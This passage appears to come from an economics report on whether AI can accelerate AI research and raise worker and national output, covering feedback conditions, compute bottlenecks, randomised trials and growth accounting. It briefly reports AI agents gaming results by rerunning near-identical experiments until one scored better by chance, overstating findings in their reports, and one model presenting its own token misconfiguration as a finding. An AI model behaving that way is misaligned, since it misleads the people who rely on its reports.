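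The Jones equation has no upper limit, so it may overestimate long-run progress in both hardware and algorithms. *GATE* adds a ceiling to each and multiplies the rate of progress by the fraction of the distance left to that ceiling, measured on a logarithmic scale. For example, if the ceiling for algorithms were a million times their current efficiency, progress would be half as fast as the Jones equation predicts once efficiency had risen a thousandfold. No one knows where the ceiling for AI algorithms is, and it can't be estimated from past growth rates if it is still far away.

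## When AI does the research

In the Jones model, research effort comes from outside the technology being improved, as when a company hires people and buys compute. AI is unusual because it can do some of the research on itself. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, which adds to research effort and leads to still better algorithms. Economic models show that this loop might not lead to an intelligence explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last and the extra effort may be too small to make up for this. The mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to such an explosion.

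### The condition for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress speeds up while staff, chips and other outside inputs stay the same. Their condition follows from the growth equation of the Jones model, where A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort:

g_A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Suppose A rises by 1 percent. Capability then rises by c percent, where c is the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency. If research effort rises by u percent for each 1 percent gain in capability, it rises by u × c percent in total. The extra effort raises the growth rate by λ × u × c percent, while the greater difficulty of finding new ideas lowers it by β percent. Progress speeds up if the first effect is larger. Dividing both by β, and writing r for the return to research, λ/β, gives

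r × u × c > 1

If the product is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate. If it is lower, progress slows unless outside inputs grow, but the feedback still helps. If staff and compute grow steadily, for example, a product of 0.5 at least doubles the long-run rate of progress, because the gains from successive rounds add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

### A first calibration

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that r is 1. They set c to 6.5, their value for the elasticity of capability (the exponential of the ECI score) with respect to training compute. This assumes that better algorithms raise capability as much as the equivalent amount of compute. The condition becomes u > 1/6.5, so each ECI point must raise research effort by about 15 percent. Equivalently, the 4.5 points gained from doubling algorithmic efficiency must at least double research effort.

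For comparison, they use figures from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside the company's coding agent. Studies at that time had found no clear benefit to engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. This gives

u = ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

or about 9 percent per point, and a product of 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56. On these numbers, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by about half, when it would need to raise it by 100 percent. To meet the condition over the same 16 points, Claude would have had to make research almost 12 times as productive.

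### Weak points in the calibration

The fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 percent per point. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined records of work sessions by seven of its own staff, but warns that even these measured savings probably overstate the real ones.

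More productive staff, like extra staff, raise total effort by much less if experimental compute doesn't grow. With a weight of one third on staff, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises total effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or 1.6, which is only 3 percent per ECI point.

However, the 9 percent is an average over a period when AI's usefulness was rising quickly. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those would have been worth 17 percent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect u to keep rising, so a low average for the past two years doesn't rule out an acceleration soon.

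They also suggest estimating u from spending. If a company spends a share S of its research budget on running AI systems, 1 percent more AI labour should add S percent to research effort. Older studies of the trade-off between training and inference imply that one ECI point is worth 15 to 30 percent more AI labour. So u lies between 0.15 × S and 0.3 × S, and it can reach the threshold only if AI labour takes at least half of the research budget. Even the 9 percent estimate would require S to be 29 percent, which is probably a far larger share than Anthropic spent for most of that period. But no company publishes S, and the studies date from 2023, before coding agents.

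The values of r and c are also uncertain. Their product is the number of ECI points that algorithms add each year divided by the growth rate of research effort. The table holds c at 6.5 and assumes research effort triples each year. Required gains per point are in natural logarithms.

| Algorithmic efficiency, gain per year | r | ECI points per year from algorithms | Required gain in effort per point | Required gain over 16 points |
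|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 6 | 18% | 19 times |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 7 | 15% | 12 times |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 12 | 9% | 4.5 times |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 15 | 7% | 3 times |

If Anson Ho's best guess of 10 times a year is right, a fourfold gain in research effort would already have been enough. But algorithms would then add 15 ECI points a year, and the best score has risen by only 14 a year since September 2024, from algorithms and training compute together. Fivefold annual growth in training compute should have added about 10 of those points. That would leave fewer than 4 for algorithms and double the threshold to about 30 percent. This check is rough because outsiders know little about training compute since 2024, but it makes the bottom rows of the table hard to believe if c is 6.5.

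An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose two parts of a training run each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The run then needs 0.5 + 0.05 = 55 percent of the original compute, a 1.8-fold gain, and further work on that part cannot raise the total gain above twofold. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in speeding up inference, and less with new model designs.

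### If AI could do all the work

The condition becomes simpler once AI can replace human researchers completely. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort then grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, so u × c equals 1 and progress accelerates if r is above 1.

Chan and colleagues argue that this could happen. They estimate that a single leading developer has enough compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's systems. They calculate that, with r between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

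Those values of r leave out compute, and including it lowers r to about 1, the borderline for acceleration. Chan and colleagues discuss other obstacles. The supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress, and a training run can take three months or more regardless of its designers' skill. They suggest possible ways around both, such as synthetic data and repeated post-training of the same model, but accept that nobody knows how far these can go.

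Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, questions a different assumption of the Jones model, that enough first-year students can always replace a brilliant researcher. Tadepalli divides research into tasks, some of which AI can't do at all. A lasting acceleration then requires AI both to take over the remaining tasks quickly enough and to supply more labour per chip. If AI only gets cheaper to run, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research, and if it only learns new tasks, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more of them.

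Each requirement has its own r, which must be above 1. To estimate how fast AI takes over tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli estimates that r is 3.45 for new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. When Tadepalli varied the inputs at random within the range of published evidence, both values were above 1 in 49 percent of cases.

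Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of cases, and its estimate divides by staff growth alone. If total research effort triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return falls from 1.07 to 0.84. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, which may be the most serious bottleneck.

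### Can labour replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research effort as a function of experimental compute, E, and research labour, L, which can be human or AI:

R = (aE^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here a is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = E^a × L^(1−a). The table shows how research effort changes when labour grows and experimental compute stays fixed, with equal weights on the two.

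| Increase in research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |

With a σ of 0.5, even a million AI researchers could at most double research effort, because they would be waiting for experiments to run. The condition for acceleration under full automation therefore depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1/(1 − a), which is 3 when labour has a weight of one third. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

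One estimate of σ comes from how companies responded to prices. A company that minimises its costs buys more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and σ measures the strength of this response. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations. Compute per employee rose much faster than the ratio of wages to compute prices, which gives an estimated σ of 2.58 and implies that labour can easily replace compute.

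In their second version, Whitfill and Wu count experiments instead of operations, because a test on a small model may reveal little about a large one. They define E as the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its leading models. Chips got cheaper, but leading models grew so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't do without the experiments. This version's estimate of σ is −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

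The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experimental compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the second version most, because it fixes the number of large experiments at the same value for every year and company. The result then depends on how headcount changed rather than on any record of experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

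Better experiments might loosen the limit that compute places on research. If researchers can predict reliably from runs a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Scaling laws show that some such predictions work. But the limit will loosen over time only if the predictions keep improving as models grow, and nobody has measured whether they do. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much labour or twice as much compute, which would be cheaper than randomly assigning compute to research teams.

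### How companies use their compute

Experiments already take most of the research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of released models. Other studies found similar ratios at Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. These figures do not match the ratio of one to three that Whitfill and Wu used, although a wrong ratio would not bias their estimates if it stayed constant. The figures also mean that companies have little compute left to move to experiments. If OpenAI had cancelled all its final training runs, its experimental compute would have risen by only a ninth.

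An interruption in 2026 showed the demand for this compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes security restrictions that the company placed on its Astra model in August. Over the following week, chip use for training experiments on models of that class fell by 59 percent. Researchers used the free chips for experiments on other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. OpenAI says compute may become a more important limit as others ease.

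Slower growth in compute holds back both training and experiments. In a 2025 study of compute slowdowns, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker attributed 46 percent of the growth in METR's time horizon to algorithms, a figure that Tadepalli adopts. At the recent rate, a 20-fold increase in the horizon takes about 1.6 years. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the same increase would take 3.4 years. Algorithmic progress would probably slow too, because companies would have fewer chips for experiments and some improvements only help at larger scale.

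### Revenue and chip investment

A company with better models can earn more and buy more chips, so compute doesn't have to stay fixed. In a 2026 paper, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out the general condition for such feedback. As Cunningham and colleagues apply it, the strengths of the feedback channels add up, and progress accelerates if the sum is above 1.

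The new quantity is y, the percentage by which a company's budget rises when capability rises by 1 percent. No one has measured it. A rough upper figure comes from assuming that rising capability causes all of the roughly threefold yearly growth in AI companies' revenue, and that budgets grow at the same rate as revenue. If capability rises by 14 ECI points a year, y is then ln 3 / 14, or 0.078. The table also assumes that compute takes two thirds of the research budget, and it leaves out extra spending on data.

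| Channel | Formula | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Better models improve algorithms | r × u × c | 0.56 |
| Revenue buys training compute | y × c | 0.51 |
| Revenue buys compute for research | r × y × c × 2/3 | 0.34 |
| Total | | 1.41 |

The total is well above 1, but it falls to about 1 if capability causes only half of the revenue growth. Much of that growth may come from customers discovering what existing models can do. Investors supply most of the money that AI companies spend, so budgets depend on expectations as well as revenue.

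This kind of acceleration would be slower than acceleration driven by algorithms alone. A developer can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, but a large data centre takes about two years to build. The calculation also assumes that extra money buys chips at unchanged prices, which a shortage of memory or electricity would prevent. Local opposition is another obstacle. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues quote from *The Economist*, developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

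For the whole economy, y would have to describe how GDP responds to AI, and AI's measured contribution to GDP is still small. Chan and colleagues cite Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek for a more favorable possibility, in which AI automates research on chips as well as software. If automation in both fields is fast enough, it could in principle make up for the tasks that remain hard to automate.

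### What AI researchers have achieved so far

AI companies report that their own use of AI is growing very rapidly. OpenAI says that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' work for every day of human work. Its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI's later report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), puts the figure at $2,400. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August.

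These figures mostly measure inputs and activity. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, twice the productivity gain its staff reported. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher, but its researchers also had far more compute than in 2025, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from AI. Outsiders can't check much of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that nearly all such information comes from patchy, voluntary disclosures.

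Success rates are closer to a measure of output. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents failed 75 percent of the time at writing complex code for inference. In the first half of the year, researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Uneven ability limits the gain in research effort. If AI doubles the speed of half the work and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes 75 percent of its former time.

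*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time. Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved none of the gain. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and their reports overstated the results. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training also fell short, which suggests that models have trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

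The test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast. Even so, misleading reports reduce the value of AI labour, because a person has to check every result. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. In its two case studies, agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. Most benchmarks avoid this difficulty by using tasks whose answers are easy to check.

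AI does much better when people choose the problem and its job is to decide which experiment to run next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much experimental compute 20 models and 24 human experts each needed to reach the same score on eight research problems. The same coding agent ran all the models' experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.7 to 5 months.

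Doubling every three months is a 16-fold gain in a year, while the world's AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold. If the gain carried over to real research, choosing experiments better would increase what researchers get from their experimental compute faster than new chips add to it. Those who expect acceleration rely on this kind of substitution. But some tasks had only two experts, and the trend covers less than a year. The gains from choosing experiments well are also limited, because a project that avoids every useless experiment must still run the useful ones.

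## Experiments and surveys on workers' output

Economists measure AI's effect on workers' output with randomised trials, which give a random subset of workers access to AI. Most trials compare people given one model with people given none, so they can't show how much more people would produce with a better model. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has run two experiments that vary the model.

### Translators

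Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, recruited 300 professional translators through freelance websites and randomly assigned each to one of 13 language models or to a control group without AI. The translators worked on short business, academic and literary texts, translating from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text unaided, to measure skill, and then five more, which took about ten minutes each without AI. They earned $10 for the whole set, plus $2 for each text that graders scored at 6 or more out of 7.

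Translators with any of the models took 414 seconds per text, compared with 601 seconds for the control group. Among those with a model, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the time by 12.3 percent and raised the grade by 0.25 points, or 0.18 standard deviations. It also raised earnings per minute, which reflect both speed and quality, by 16.1 percent. The gains went mostly to slower translators, with the time per text falling by 21.1 percent for the slower half and 4.9 percent for the faster half.

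### Consultants, data analysts and managers

The second experiment covers longer and more varied work. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks such as analysing test results, evaluating suppliers' contracts and correcting a junior colleague's report. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. An acceptable answer earned $15, and a grade of 5 or more out of 7 earned another $15. Participants again worked with one of 13 models or without one.

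Each year of model progress, measured by release date, cut the time per task by about 8 percent. A tenfold increase in training compute cut it by about 6 percent, but this estimate is not statistically significant. Its 95 percent interval runs from 16 percent less time to 6 percent more.

Merali calculated how much of the yearly gain compute could account for and attributed the rest to algorithms. Training compute grew about 6.1-fold a year, or 0.79 orders of magnitude. At the estimated slope, that accounts for 4.8 points of the 8.3-point yearly gain. Merali reports the split as 56 percent compute and 44 percent algorithms, although 4.8 out of 8.3 points gives a split of 58 and 42 percent.

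The split is very uncertain because, within the interval for the compute slope, compute could account for none of the gain or all of it. The two slopes also come from different groups. The yearly trend includes the control group, as if its members had used a model from November 2022, so it partly measures the benefit of having any AI. The compute slope covers only people who had a model, and it is not adjusted for release date, so it may include some of the benefit of better algorithms.

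Better models did not lead to better finished work. On the analytical tasks, the models' own answers improved by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best averaged above 6 out of 7. People averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.35 with it, whichever model they had. People using AI therefore improved the weaker models' answers but made the strongest models' answers worse, which could happen if they didn't recognise the better answers.

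Merali also reports that access to any model raised base earnings per minute by 81 percent, but this figure depends on the baseline. The 81 percent is a gain of $0.56 divided by $0.69, the constant in a regression. The unadjusted gain was $0.49, or 50 percent of the control group's simple average of $0.98. Average time fell by 143 seconds out of about 1,600, which is not statistically significant.

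Earnings per minute can rise this much because the average depends heavily on the fastest workers. Two people who each finish a $15 task in 25 minutes earn $0.60 a minute. If one takes 10 minutes and the other 40, they still average 25 minutes, but their average earnings are $0.94 a minute.

### From a slope to output per hour

In the second experiment, the logarithm of time fell by 0.061 for each tenfold increase in compute. Dividing 0.061 by ln 10 (about 2.3) gives an elasticity of output per hour with respect to training compute of 0.026. The equivalent estimate for translators is 0.041. The table applies both elasticities to the growth rates of frontier training compute and its cost, assuming that quality stays the same.

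| Source of extra training compute | Growth per year | Output per hour, professional tasks | Output per hour, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware, fixed budget | 1.4 times | +0.9% | +1.4% |
| Larger budget, fixed hardware prices | 3.5 times | +3.4% | +5.2% |
| Both | 5 times | +4.3% | +6.7% |

With a fixed budget, hardware improvement alone would take almost seven years to provide ten times the compute. A professional who takes 26 minutes per task would then take about 24.5, completing 2.45 tasks an hour instead of 2.31. Most of the yearly gain in the table therefore depends on developers continuing to spend more. Better algorithms would add about 3.5 percent a year if Merali's split is right.

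Extending these slopes far beyond the data is risky. The translation experiment covered little more than a hundredfold range of compute. Merali's estimate of a 12.3 percent time saving comes from a straight-line fit, in which each tenfold increase in compute saves 51 seconds. A second version, fitted to the logarithm of time, gives a saving of about 9 percent per tenfold increase. Five tenfold increases above the experiment's average compute, the straight line predicts 160 seconds per text and the logarithmic version predicts 260. After nine, the straight line predicts a negative time.

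The projection also depends on its starting point. Merali starts from the 81 percent gain, extends the 8 percent yearly trend for five years, and concludes that people using AI would be 175 percent more productive at these tasks than people without it. Starting from a 50 percent gain gives 128 percent, and starting from the 9 percent saving in average time gives 67 percent.

The slopes also describe people using a chatbot. Merali found smaller and statistically insignificant yearly gains on tasks that needed several steps and outside tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, but the participants' models had little access to tools. Agents that can do such work themselves could raise gains above the trend, though the time people need to read and judge the results could flatten it.

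### Trials with experienced developers

METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, tested whether AI speeds up experienced programmers working on their own projects (METR 2026). Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent, although the developers had believed that AI was making them faster.

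Workers' experience may partly explain why other studies found more favourable results. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites three field experiments in which 4,867 developers completed 26 percent more tasks with earlier AI assistants, and less experienced developers gained more. The slower translators also gained more in Merali's experiment. Someone who knows a project well has less to learn from a model and may have to correct advice that doesn't fit how the project works.

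METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18 percent less time, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

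Some developers refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR forbade AI.

Withholding tasks from a trial can lower the measured saving, as an invented example shows. A developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't help with the other five, so it saves 5 of the 20 hours, or 25 percent. If the developer withholds three of the tasks where AI helps, the measured saving is 2 of 14 hours, or 14 percent.

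Agents also made time harder to measure, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would prevent developers from holding work back, but would be less like their normal jobs.

### What workers report

Surveys don't require taking AI away from anyone, and they produce much larger estimates than experiments. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. For one of these questions, the median was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

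METR separated speed from value because AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work and the other 4 using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the researcher can truthfully report being 3.9 times as fast. But without AI, the researcher would never have built the website. If the website is worth only as much as 8 hours of ordinary work, the week's output is worth 44 hours of ordinary work instead of 40, a gain of 10 percent.

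Even when the questions are about value, respondents have to imagine a hypothetical month of work. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

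Selection bias may have raised the figures further. METR received responses from only about 2 percent of the people it emailed, and people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond.

Surveys and experiments differ partly because the surveys cover newer, better tools. Most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later. METR knows of only one study that collected both kinds of evidence from the same people, its own 2025 trial. That trial's 40-point error came from 16 developers using early-2025 tools, so subtracting it from a 2026 survey's result would not give a reliable estimate.

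### Evidence on coding agents

The largest study of recent agents is observational. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, as the company introduced Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. They estimate that engineers who adopted these agents merged about 24 percent more pull requests (proposed code changes) than they otherwise would have, and that the gain lasted through April. The engineers already had older AI tools, so this gain is in addition to any from those tools.

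The engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the researchers could predict what adopters would have done without the agents. Busier engineers were more likely to try Copilot CLI and to keep using it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also acknowledge that pull requests vary greatly in size and value. If an engineer uses an agent to split one large change into three small ones, the number of pull requests triples without any increase in useful code.

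Such counts can miss how well people understand the work they produce. In a small randomised study, *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their code, and the others had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. The students with the agent finished faster and more accurately but understood their code much less well. When all the students then extended the game without the agent, the agent group did only slightly better than the chatbot group. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse on the extension.

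Both groups used GPT-4.1, which is much weaker than current models, and an experienced engineer might review code more carefully than a student. But the result illustrates how a gain on one task can slow down later work. A trial that measures time only until the first version works includes the gain but misses the later slowdown.

Coding studies are hard to combine because they use different measures. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, and a typical study uses about five of them. The most-quoted figure is that GitHub Copilot makes developers 55 percent faster. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), it comes from a narrow test in which GitHub's own researchers timed 95 developers building one small web server.

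### What models can do unaided

If a model's work is good enough to use without checking, the user's skill and time no longer limit output. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None of the models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the organisation's standard for employees.

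In an earlier round of the same test, the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, satisfied 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to a person (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An employee would have had to notice the mistake and repeat the work.

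These results seem to conflict with Merali's, in which the best models working alone outscored people. Merali's analytical tasks were short and self-contained, while Epoch AI's required models to gather context, use tools and exercise judgement. Epoch AI tested far newer models, so their weaker results must owe a great deal to the difference in tasks.

Performance is improving quickly on another test of complete projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* measures how often AI produces work at least as good as a paid freelancer's, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The best agent met this standard on 2.5 percent of projects when the test came out, and Fable 5 later reached 15.8 percent.

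### From a faster task to more output

Checking and correcting a model's work can take up much of the time the model saves. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. With an agent, the worker spends 5 minutes writing instructions and 15 minutes reviewing the result, plus 40 minutes fixing it if it isn't good enough. The time the agent takes doesn't count, because the worker does something else in the meantime.

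| Share of results that need fixing | Worker's average time per task | Output per hour compared with working by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50 minutes | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 40 minutes | 1.5 times |
| 25% | 30 minutes | 2 times |
| None, but the worker still reviews | 20 minutes | 3 times |
| None, and the worker stops reviewing | 5 minutes | 12 times |

A failure rate of 50 percent is realistic for some work. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that recent agents wrote and that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. The largest gain in the table comes at the end, when the worker no longer needs to check. Epoch AI is approaching that point with basic charts, which it dropped from its test because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable one on the first try. A slope measured while workers still check everything could therefore badly underestimate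 how much a slightly better model would help.

Waiting can cancel the gain if the worker has nothing else to do. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on a test of computer use. If the worker in the example sat idle for that long and half the results needed fixing, each task would take 80 minutes, longer than doing it by hand. Running several agents at once avoids the idle time, but the worker must review several sets of results and remember what each agent was doing.

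As in AI research, a gain on one kind of task shrinks when spread over a whole job. If a fraction s of a worker's time goes to tasks that AI makes k times as fast, and the worker divides the saved time among all tasks in the old proportions, total output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s / k)

If s is 30 percent and k is 1.5, the worker produces 11 percent more. Even if AI made those tasks instantaneous, the gain would be only 43 percent. A worker who can shift time towards the tasks where AI helps most may gain more, but only if there is enough valuable work of that kind. The researcher who built a website did much more of the work AI does well and gained 10 percent.

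Some of the extra work also falls on colleagues, whose time a trial of individual workers doesn't measure. If engineers spend 10 percent of their week reviewing pull requests, 24 percent more pull requests would take up another 2.4 percent of the week. Faulty code that gets through review takes more time later. The blog post *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* notes that DORA, a research programme that surveys software teams, has linked AI use to faster delivery but less stable software.

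## From cheaper AI to national output

Doing one task faster adds little to a country's output if most of the country's work stays the same. Economists use growth accounting to calculate how much an improvement in one part of the economy adds to the whole, and they can compare the result with national statistics.

### Growth accounting and Hulten's theorem

The basic equation of growth accounting is

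g_Y = s_K × g_K + s_L × g_L + g_TFP

Here g_Y is the growth rate of output, g_K and g_L are the growth rates of capital (machines, buildings and software) and labour, and s_K and s_L are their shares of national income. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output an economy gets from given inputs, and its growth is measured as a residual, as algorithmic efficiency is. Suppose capital earns 40 percent of income and grows by 4 percent, while labour earns 60 percent and grows by 0.5 percent. Together they account for 1.6 + 0.3 = 1.9 percentage points of output growth. If output grows by 3 percent, the remaining 1.1 points are TFP growth.

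According to Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, a small efficiency gain in one input raises output by the gain multiplied by that input's share of total cost. If AI is 1 percent of cost and becomes 10 percent more efficient, output rises by 0.1 percent, because the economy can use the saved resources elsewhere. Firms will also buy more AI, but this adds almost nothing to output when the gain is small, because another dollar spent on AI was already worth no more than a dollar spent on anything else.

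### Large price falls

The theorem is only an approximation for large gains, because the cost share changes along the way. If AI starts with a cost share s and its price falls to a fraction p of the old one, output rises by a factor of

(1 − s + s × p^(1−σ))^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI and other inputs. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes p^(−s).) The table applies it to an AI share of 1 percent and a price fall of 90 percent, followed by a second fall of 90 percent.

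| σ | Gain in output | AI's share of cost afterwards | Further gain from the second fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 1% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 9% | 9% | 83% |

When σ is 0.5, firms buy more AI as it gets cheaper but spend less on it, so each further price fall raises output less. Even free AI would raise output by only 2 percent. About half of that gain would come from moving the resources that used to produce AI into other work, and the other half from having unlimited AI. When σ is 2, firms use AI in place of other inputs, its share of cost grows, and the next price fall raises output far more than the first.

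A low σ describes an economy with bottlenecks, or "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive. A person must still decide which matrix to invert, even though the computer can then invert it almost instantly.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate how much GDP would rise if AI did some tasks with infinite productivity. Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, and automating it completely would raise GDP by about 2 percent at a σ of 0.5. They also consider a case where AI automates half of all paid work, which accounts for about a third of GDP. Output would then rise by only 19 percent at their preferred σ of 0.3, but by 50 percent at 0.5, and it would more than triple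 at 0.75.

These calculations keep the inputs to all other tasks fixed, so they leave out what displaced workers could produce elsewhere. If those workers moved to the remaining tasks and were as valuable there, the 19 percent gain would become 78 percent. That assumption is optimistic, since an accountant can't quickly become an electrician. But the result depends on what displaced workers do next as well as on σ.

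### Computers in the 1990s

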